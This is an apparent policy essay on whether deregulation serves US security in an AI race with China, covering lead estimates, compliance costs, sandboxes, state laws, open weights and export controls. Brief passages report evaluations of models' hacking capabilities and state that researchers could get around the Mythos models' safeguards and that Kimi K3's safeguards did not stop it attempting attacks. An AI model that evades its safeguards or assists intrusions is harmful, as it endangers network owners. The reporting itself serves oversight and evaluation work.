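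Abiri accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation serves it. He finds three assumptions in the argument for deregulation: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more to a country's security than it takes away. He thinks the argument needs all three, and that all three are false.

The assumptions also depend on one another. Loosening a rule makes a country safer only if the months of lead it gains, multiplied by the value of each month, outweigh the added danger. The harm from a delay therefore depends on more than its length, since three weeks of lead could decide everything or a year of lead could be worth nothing.

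### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The best American model scored 9.3 percent higher than the best Chinese model in January 2024, but only 1.7 percent higher in February 2025. Rivals catch up by reading papers, hiring, downloading models and training their own on the outputs of stronger ones. Falling prices also help them, as the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

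Those figures are out of date, and newer estimates conflict with each other. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The two sets of estimates must be based on different measures, since Bloomberg's figure was still 9 percent in May.

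The gap between Chinese and American models looks different again when measured in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capabilities index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

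A gap of 3 percent and a gap of eight months can both be correct. Many tests have a ceiling, so the best models crowd together near the top. DeepSeek's latest score on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, was 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, according to 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) ("Latest Report: US AI Lead over China Falls to 3%, a Record Low"). That is a gap of about 3 percent. But the size of a gap depends heavily on what people test. These are some of CAISI's results for V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in percent of tasks solved:

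| Type of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 96 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 90 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 74 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 46 |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 78 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 32 |

Someone who looked only at the mathematics would conclude that China had caught up.

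CAISI combines such results using a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). The institute converts abilities into points, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6 percent of the time, so the same difference in ability produces a gap of less than five percentage points.

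Researchers measure how many months a Chinese model lags by finding when an American model first performed as well. The answer depends on the tests. DeepSeek's figures show V4 Pro matching American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's show it matching GPT-5, which was eight months old. Part of the difference may come from CAISI's use of non-public tests such as PortBench, since a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which lessens the concern that a US agency would favour American models.

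Estimates of the lead also depend on how one handles the gaps between releases, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 150 in January and 156 in June, and a Chinese model scores 153 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if compared with the January model, which it beats, but four months behind if compared with the June model, which still outscores it. Assuming that American scores rose steadily between January and June gives a lag of six and a half months.

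Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which include China's strongest, are four months behind closed ones in 2026, with an average gap of eight points on its index. But a separate Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace it takes about seven months to rise eight points, rather than four.

Impressions of the American lead can change quickly, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. When it appeared in July 2026, it had "all but erased" that lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), which cited a ranking for designing web pages and other front-end code. A week later, the British and American testing institutes published results from hacking tasks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's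 network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

Even there, China has been catching up. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute found recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

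All these measurements compare models that the public can use. Companies finish a model weeks or months before they release it, and they may keep some for themselves. If an American company holds a finished model back for three months and a Chinese company releases its own after one, a public gap of seven months means a real gap of nine. Outsiders can't check how long either company waited. A company that delays a release for safety reasons will also appear to have lost part of its lead when it hasn't.

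The American lead is probably between four and nine months in general ability, and longer for the hardest tasks. A lead of months can persist, though Abiri treats it as one that doesn't last. The United States hasn't pulled away, but according to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

Chips are the most likely reason for America's lead. The United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end computing capacity for AI and China has 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. Brookings reports that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of computing power because of export controls and a lack of capital. David Feith, who supports the controls, argues that this advantage will last only if American policy preserves it. The United States kept its lead both under President Biden's executive order on AI and after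 the order's repeal. This suggests that chips matter more than the mild safety rules America has had so far.

### How much rules slow developers down

Rules that delay product releases shorten a lead once, while rules that slow research keep shortening it. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and makes its companies wait 30 days before releasing each new model. Its lead in released models shrinks to six months and stays there, because each later model is also only 30 days late. If a rule instead makes research 10 percent slower, the United States loses 1.2 months of its lead every year, and China catches up in just under six years. Catching up would take longer if Chinese laboratories make some of their progress by copying American models, because slower American research would then slow them too.

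Most American rules on frontier models so far, such as SB 53's duty to publish safety frameworks, do neither. Requiring a licence for each new model before release would be different. Abiri argues that good procedures can make even strict approval fast. He cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set it deadlines. But a ten-month review would still be longer than America's lead in AI.

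The best evidence that digital rules hurt innovation comes from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, but nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches should also mean fewer successful ones. Using a model of the market, the team estimated that the law would eventually cut the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. The law's effect is hard to isolate, because it applied to nearly the whole store at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and because Google was removing low-quality apps in the same years.

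Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018) compared Europe with the United States and found that young European technology companies got about 18 percent fewer venture capital deals in the months after the law took effect. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that European companies cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent relative to similar American companies, much as if the law had made data 20 percent more expensive.

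Anu Bradford replies in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that rules like these don't explain why Europe has fallen behind. She blames shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were giants years before the GDPR. Her argument is compatible with the findings on apps and data, because a law can reduce the number of apps without being the reason Europe has no company like Google.

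**Environmental law.** Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to make improvements that can more than cover the cost of complying. Economists have since tested this "Porter hypothesis" many times. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer (1997) studied American manufacturing and found that when an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 1 percent, its research spending later rose by 0.15 percent. They found no clear effect on patents. A review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues (2013) called the link between strict rules and innovation "fairly well established", but found mixed evidence on whether this innovation makes companies more competitive. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017) concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

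These studies suggest that strict environmental rules rarely ruin an industry and usually produce cleaner technology. Abiri goes too far in using them to argue that there is no real trade-off. He also credits California's rules on zero-emission cars with creating Tesla, but the company had a large federal loan too, and one success can't show what rules do on average.

Some of his other evidence isn't about AI regulation. IBM reported that new data standards cut by about 60 percent the time it took to clear data for use, but the company had chosen to adopt those standards. Another figure, that 57 percent of institutional investors wanted clearer rules, comes from a survey about digital assets. He does acknowledge that bad rules are expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, America's response to the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

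The GDPR findings are relevant to AI rules that affect many small companies, such as the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under those, a start-up selling recruitment software has to do much of the same paperwork as a large competitor. But the race argument is mostly about frontier models, which only a few very rich companies build. The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A $5 million compliance department would cost such a company no more than 1 percent of its revenue.

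Environmental law is a looser comparison. Regulators can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe, but nobody can yet measure the safety of an AI model nearly as well. A company that builds a cleaner engine can also sell it. The studies also found that rules steer innovation towards what they require, so AI rules might produce more safety research and slower progress in capability. That could be a good outcome, but supporters of the race argument fear the slower progress.

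Direct measurements of what AI rules cost are scarce because the most demanding rules haven't applied yet. The best-known figures are forecasts from 2021. A study for the European Commission estimated that the AI Act could add up to 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system if the company had no suitable procedures in place. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied that percentage to all AI spending and predicted that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. The team behind the Commission study objected that most AI systems wouldn't be high-risk. If a tenth of spending goes to high-risk systems, a 17 percent overhead on them comes to 1.7 percent of the total.

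China comes closer to a real test. It began requiring security assessments of public chatbots in August 2023, whereas Biden's order mostly called for developers of the largest models to report on their tests. Yet David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in January 2025 that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Abiri cites a report that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. Chinese developers still narrowed the gap during the years when they faced the stricter rules. They might have closed it faster without them, and the Chinese rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

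The drawbacks of strict rules would matter more if the main contest is over who uses AI best. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin says he thinks this is the main contest, because good models are becoming cheap and plentiful. If he is right, rules for hospitals, banks and employers affect a country's position more than rules for frontier developers, and the GDPR findings are more worrying. But Graylin expects sensible rules to help adoption, since people who are afraid of AI will be slow to use it.

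### What being first is worth

The strongest reason to protect a lead is that it might become permanent. Transformer reports that this idea spread among Biden administration officials, who worried that human-level AI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in 2024 that a group of democracies should build powerful AI quickly while keeping the best chips from their rivals. They could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for political reform, and use superior military power to face down those that refused. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

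On this view, even a short lead could matter. If a new AI model could disable an enemy's weapons or break into any of its computers, a few months might be enough to use it. Supporters of this view need not want a war. They would say that a country with such power can deter attacks without using it, and that somebody will have it first in any case.

Graylin doubts that there is such a finish line. AI improves continuously in many ways, and rivals copy what works. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years and didn't give it control of the world. He puts the current gap in AI at only two or three months, well below most measured estimates, but even a seven-month lead in building new models does little for an army that uses models more than a year old. Approving an AI model for secret military work in the United States can take more than a year, and he cites reports that American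 planners recently prepared operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old.

The value of a few months' lead is clearer in defence, where a country whose AI models find software flaws first can repair its own systems before rivals have similar tools. K3 failed on all 41 flaws in the Chrome test, which suggests that this advantage was real in July 2026. But it helps only if the developer gives defenders the model early and delays the general release, and a race to release models first discourages that delay.

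Abiri argues that hurrying makes everyone less safe, including the leading country. A capability that appears in one country soon appears in others, possibly without the original safeguards. His main worries for the next few years are cyberattacks and false information produced on a large scale. His later worries are AI help with biological weapons and, eventually, AI systems that nobody can control.

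The evidence for shared danger is strongest in hacking. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI report that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be much harder for K3 to attack. But K3 is an open-weight model, and according to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

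American rules don't bind Moonshot, however, which is a serious problem for Abiri's argument. If a dangerous capability will come from China anyway, American restraint may only change who has it first. One possible answer is that followers depend on the leader, so a slower frontier delays the danger everywhere. The strength of this answer depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, which nobody has measured. A better answer is that many protections work no matter who built the model. Laws that make companies check orders for synthetic DNA would stop some attackers whether they used Claude or Kimi, and would cost AI developers nothing.

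His case about the distant future is weaker. He relies heavily on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which stolen model weights and fear of losing push the United States and China towards disaster. A scenario can explain how something might happen, but it isn't evidence that it will. History provides better evidence that people in a race take risks they don't understand. Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan (2017) studied earlier military technologies and found that American officials went ahead with thermonuclear tests without having imagined the danger of fallout, because they feared a failure of deterrence more.

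### If AI speeds up AI research

Even a short lead could grow if AI models begin to do much of the work of improving AI. Suppose an American company builds a model that makes its research four times as fast, and a Chinese company builds an equally good one seven months later. In those seven months the American company does research that would have taken 28 months at the old pace. The Chinese company is still seven months behind, but the gap between their models' abilities has become four times as large.

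There are reasons to expect less than that. Experiments need chips and time, however clever the researcher is. If AI makes half of the work four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, research as a whole is only 1.6 times as fast, and seven months produce about 11 months' worth of progress. The Chinese company can also learn from whatever the American company publishes or sells. But a company with a large enough advantage might stop selling its best model, leaving rivals with no answers to copy.

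This possibility changes which rules matter. A company can use a new model for research as soon as it works, so a rule delaying public release would hardly slow this process, but a rule on how companies use models internally could slow it a great deal. The internal rule would also apply when mistakes are most dangerous, because the company would be relying on a barely tested model to do its research. A company seven months ahead could use some of that time for testing and still stay ahead, but one that believed its rival was only weeks behind would be tempted to skip testing.

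## How regulators experiment, and why they need both rules and openness

Instead of relying on forecasts of what strict AI rules cost, governments can try a rule and change it once they see the results. This is regulatory innovation, the invention and testing of new ways to regulate, as distinct from innovation by companies. It works as a cycle:

1. A government issues a provisional rule that gives companies duties and makes them keep or publish records.
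2. Companies act under the rule.
3. The regulator observes the results.
4. Outsiders, such as researchers and journalists, check them.
5. The government revises the rule, or another government copies it.

California's SB 53 went through most of this cycle in about six months. The law took effect in January 2026, large developers published their safety frameworks, and anyone could compare them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complied with a document that describes its precautions only in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more. In June two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. It copies some of SB 53's wording almost verbatim, but would also let the Commerce Department set a minimum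 quality for these frameworks. That would fix the weakness California's law had revealed, whether or not the drafters had xAI in mind.

Without a rule, a regulator has little to observe, because companies choose what to report and those with the most to hide can report nothing. A duty that companies can easily avoid is not much better. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of software that largely decides who gets a job, but each employer judges whether the rule covers its software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers, and they found audits on only 18. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or didn't use such software.

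Without openness, regulators judge their own work, and they have an interest in finding that it succeeded. They also lose the chance to compare alternatives. If every company must use the same kind of label, the regulator won't learn whether another kind would have worked better. A government that ignores foreign results can't learn from other countries' mistakes.

### Three kinds of openness

"Openness" can mean room for companies to try new products and new ways of complying. It can also mean that the public and foreign governments can examine a rule and its results. In AI, it often means open-weight models.

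A country can have one of these without the others. Chinese developers release open-weight models, but the state does not publish most of the information in its algorithm registry. An American developer can publish its safety framework and submit to audits without releasing any weights.

Rules and openness can support each other, though politicians often speak of balancing them as if more of one always meant less of the other. SB 53 made scrutiny easier by forcing companies to publish, and that scrutiny may now lead to a better rule. Rules can also give companies more room to try things in practice. Yao Xu, a governance researcher, argues in Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that clear limits reduce uncertainty and so make innovation more efficient. The conflict is real for bans, which leave companies no room to try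 anything, and for open weights, where openness conflicts with control.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which companies test products under temporarily adapted rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one, for financial technology start-ups, in 2015. A company had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, and show that it needed the regulator's help. Successful applicants got a restricted authorisation and a case officer. They tried their product on a limited number of customers for six months, then handed in a report. Between November 2016 and April 2019 the regulator admitted 118 companies in five groups.

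Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, examined whether companies in the sandbox found it easier to raise money. The regulator had picked promising companies that investors might have backed anyway, so the researchers compared companies already in the sandbox with companies that the regulator admitted later. They also compared sandbox companies with outside companies matched by age, industry, location and the sex of the chief executive.

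Both comparisons measure a difference in differences. If a sandbox company's funding rises from 100 to 130 while a similar company's rises from 100 to 115, the estimated effect is 15. The actual estimate was also about 15 percent, or roughly $700,000 per company. Entering the sandbox raised a company's chance of getting any new funding by 50 percent. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the later version published in the *Review of Finance*, adds that sandbox companies were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

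The gain was largest in the first six months, and after a year the team could no longer distinguish it from zero. They conclude that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. Small and young companies, which investors know least about, gained the most, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer less.

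These results support Yao's argument that clarity from a regulator can help companies, but they are much weaker evidence that the sandbox improved regulation. The 2020 paper says it was too early to measure effects on consumers or financial stability, and more funding for a company doesn't mean that its customers are safe or that officials have learned anything. Companies also weren't chosen for the sandbox at random, so they may have differed from the companies they were matched with in ways the data didn't capture, such as the quality of their ideas.

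Critics worry that sandboxes favour insiders. If investors read admission as approval, officials are in effect choosing winners, and with about 25 places in each group most companies can't get in. Investors may also have moved some of the extra money from companies outside the sandbox to those inside. Cornelli and colleagues found that sandbox companies did better even after accounting for changes in how much each investor had to spend, but that doesn't rule out such a shift. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same scheme and found evidence of benefits beyond the participants, which makes it less likely that insiders gained only what others lost.

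The EU's AI Act requires every member state to open at least one sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to August 2027. Spain started early, admitting twelve high-risk systems to a trial in 2025 and publishing guides for other companies based on the work. But most of the national schemes are too new to evaluate the way Cornelli and colleagues evaluated the British one.

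A company in an AI Act sandbox remains liable for any damage it causes, but regulators won't fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing, which partly answers the complaint about insiders. The Act is weaker on public scrutiny. The regulator writes a report on each test and its lessons, but the public can read it only if both the company and the regulator agree. Otherwise, the public has only the annual summaries that authorities must publish. Companies have little reason to publicise failures, so outsiders will probably see more of the successes.

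Sandboxes are also much better at finding common problems than rare ones. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. In a trial with 500 users, the chance of seeing even one case is about half a percent. After a general release to ten million people, there would be about a hundred cases. A sandbox is therefore sensible for testing recruitment software but poorly suited to finding out whether a frontier model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

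### China's narrow, provisional rules

China has experimented nationwide, issuing a series of narrow measures since 2022. Those on chatbots and companions are explicitly titled "interim measures". Yao calls this approach "moving fast in small steps". Officials can change the rules for companions without reopening those for chatbots, and they can reuse whatever works. For example, they created an algorithm registry for recommendation systems and later used it for synthetic media and chatbots.

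Yao sees the EU's AI Act as a warning against putting everything into one law. The Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though its main purpose was to postpone deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration of China finalized its draft chatbot rules in about three months and its companion rules in about four. Yao also thinks many countries copied the GDPR too soon. By the time their laws took effect, the EU had begun to doubt the original.

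China's agency can act quickly partly because so few people can stop it, and that lack of oversight is a drawback. Companies and experts comment on drafts, and the final texts reflect some of their comments. But no independent court can strike down its rules, and journalists can't freely investigate how the agency applies them.

The results are also hard to judge. According to Yao, nearly 800 AI models had completed the filing procedure for generative AI by May 2026. So companies follow the procedure, and it hasn't stopped them from launching products. To find out whether the procedure makes chatbots safer, a researcher would have to know how many models failed, what was wrong with them and what happened to users afterwards. Yao generally favours the system but thinks China should discuss whether the filing method needs reform.

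Some provisional rules are also hard for companies to follow. The December 2025 draft on companions required providers to train them only on government-approved information and to keep emotional profiles of users so they could intervene when someone seemed likely to self-harm. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), analysts said such provisions could be technically difficult to comply with. When every company breaks a rule a little, officials choose whom to punish, so the punishments show more about officials' priorities than about the rule.

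### American states as testing grounds

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" for the rest of the country. The American system is good at producing a variety of rules. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers, New York has given its financial regulator some power to write detailed rules, and California has done neither. Courts, journalists and researchers can examine all three approaches.

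But states work best as laboratories when what happens in one doesn't affect the others. A frontier developer usually writes a single safety framework for the whole country, so nobody can compare the models in Illinois with those in California to see whether audits help. Researchers can compare what companies did before and after the audits began, but AI will have changed a lot in that time. State comparisons are more useful for rules about how people use AI. A provider can make its companion chatbot behave differently in Oregon and Idaho, and researchers can then look for differences between users in the two states.

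States also lack staff and expertise. Under the Illinois law, developers will pay their own auditors, and Bullock notes that the law gives the state no explicit power to write more detailed rules. He predicts that auditors will compete to give developers the least trouble, creating a race to the bottom within a single state. Under the federal draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest, with $100 million a year in funding. But the draft doesn't make clear what happens when an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate.

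Companies object that different rules in every state are expensive to follow. Like other compliance costs, this matters far more to small companies than to frontier developers. If complying with each state law costs $200,000 a year and ten states pass different ones, the total is a fifth of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million, and 0.02 percent for one with sales of $10 billion. The publication duties in the three state frontier laws are substantially identical, according to Bullock. This keeps costs down but leaves less to learn from comparing the laws.

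Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them. Bullock says the moratorium would have replaced them with essentially nothing. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that in November Republicans were looking for another way to pass an override. They then left it out of the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure controversial, and describes a $150 million lobbying fight over state laws.

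In March 2026 the White House proposed that states keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting children and consumers, but no longer be allowed to regulate the development of AI, which the administration calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update reports. The Great American AI Act, which followed in June, would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. In return, it would create federal duties to publish, report incidents and submit to audits.

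Bullock calls it the best federal proposal so far, but he would not pass it as written. No existing law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody knows how many state laws would be overridden. He would accept the override if it covered only the three frontier laws. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working by September on another draft that would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

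None of these bills has become law. In 2025 supporters of an override offered almost nothing to replace the state laws, but a year later they were proposing federal versions of what the states had tried. The three-year limit in the House draft would force Congress to look at the results before renewing the override. But states couldn't test alternatives during those years, so Congress would have less to compare the federal rules with.

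### When an experiment can't be undone

The cycle depends on a government being able to reverse its decisions, which it often can't do with open-weight models because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Most models called "open" are not fully open. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), distinguishes fully open-source models, whose developers release the code, training data and weights, from open-weight models, whose developers release only the weights. Without the training data, outsiders can't check what a model learned from. But different researchers can still run the same test on exactly the same model, look inside it and repeat the test years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, notes that users can also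 keep control of their own data.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10, but the model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. If the model is closed, its developer can limit the harm to 10 by withdrawing it. If the weights are public, the harm is 100. The expected value of releasing the model at once is then 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.5 if it is closed, and 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 if it is open.

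Now suppose the developer tests the model for a few months first. The delay reduces the value of a release to 8, but the tests catch 60 percent of dangerous models, which the developer doesn't release. It releases the model 97 percent of the time, including the 2 percent of the time when the tests miss a dangerous one. For the closed model this is worth 0.97 × 8 − 0.02 × 10 = 7.56, so the delay loses more value than the tests save. For the open model it is worth 0.97 × 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.76, so testing first is the better choice. If the tests caught fewer than about 43 percent of dangerous models, the delay wouldn't be worthwhile even for the open model.

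Regulators can therefore learn about many closed models by watching people use them, but they need to do more of their learning about open-weight models before release. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) suggests how regulators might enforce pre-release testing on foreign developers. Approved auditors would test every model for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Cloud companies and websites such as Hugging Face could then host foreign open-weight models only if the models had passed. Determined criminals would still get unapproved models elsewhere, but most businesses wouldn't bother.

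Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the danger from a model also depends on whether an attacker has the expertise, computing power and motive to use it. Anthropic found serious software flaws with its Mythos model, but it used a skilled security team and a great deal of computing power. A group with those resources may already be able to attack with existing tools, while other groups may gain little from a stronger model. This weakens the case for a ban based on benchmark scores, but the argument becomes less reassuring as AI models take over more of the work that used to need experts.

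### Washington and Beijing restrict the strongest models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

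The directive came ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary early access to frontier models. On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. According to Digital Policy Alert, it withdrew the whole directive on 30 June.

The legal basis was doubtful. The department cited its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, doesn't count as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks it now. An Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued.

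The directive was also a poor experiment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish it when it took effect. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the danger justified it. Companies had no standard to meet, and other developers couldn't learn from it what would get their own models blocked. Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise, but argues that officials should never have had to improvise it from powers meant for other things.

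It also gave foreign governments a reason to avoid American models. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Fortune (2026) that until the American criteria were clearer, governments and companies would look at alternatives, including "capable Chinese open-source models". The American government can't switch those models off. A restriction that American officials justified on security grounds may therefore have made open-weight models more popular, and these are the models that governments can control least.

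Chinese officials were also considering restrictions. In July, Reuters reported that they had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Trivium China infers in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) that Beijing wanted a control like Washington's. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said in July that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

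On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Exporting technology that uses AI to help find software flaws would require a licence.

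The draft is lenient towards open-weight releases. A ministry spokesperson said that companies that open-source AI technology would receive automatic licences more or less as soon as they reported it, and that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also leaves out access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The Chinese draft would control the technology itself, whereas the American directive stopped foreigners from remotely using models that never left Anthropic's servers.

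China also began collecting records before finalising the rule. Since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, stating what it is, who will receive it and for what purpose. The spokesperson said this was partly to gauge demand for such exports. Public comments closed on 15 November. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that, within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to open-source their models and license them abroad. The account also said China would ban exports of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive category.

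On 14 July, MacCarthy wrote that the United States had established "a de-facto licensing regime" for AI models, a stronger claim than these documents make. His description fits the second half of June well, but the department had withdrawn the directive two weeks before his article appeared, and the June executive order is voluntary. Still, the order may be less voluntary in practice after what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first.

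He also wrote that China was moving towards "requiring its most capable AI models to be closed". No such rule existed then, and the October draft makes open releases easy for most models. He was right that Beijing wanted a way to control open releases. Officials can see from the registration system who plans to release what, and they could grant licences less automatically if a model worried them.

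Companies may close their models anyway. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster attributes mainly to the company's interest in selling cloud computing. Alibaba went back to releasing weights with Qwen 3.8.

Beijing may be willing to wait because its developers are behind. Chinese experts told Webster that if AI models become dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first, which would give China time to block a release or require specific precautions. This only works if news of the danger gets out. California doesn't routinely publish the incident reports it receives, and an American company that discovered a new danger in an unreleased model might tell only its own government.

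## What the race framing leaves out of policy design

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Governments that cared only about winning would have little reason to do this. The race framing draws attention to speed and rank, so officials who rely on it can miss facts that should change their policies.

### Several contests and no common finish

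Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are competing in several fields at once. He lists the most advanced AI models, chips and data centres, influence over which technologies and standards the world uses, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one field doesn't automatically bring a lead in another. He thinks the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American companies stay ahead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines.

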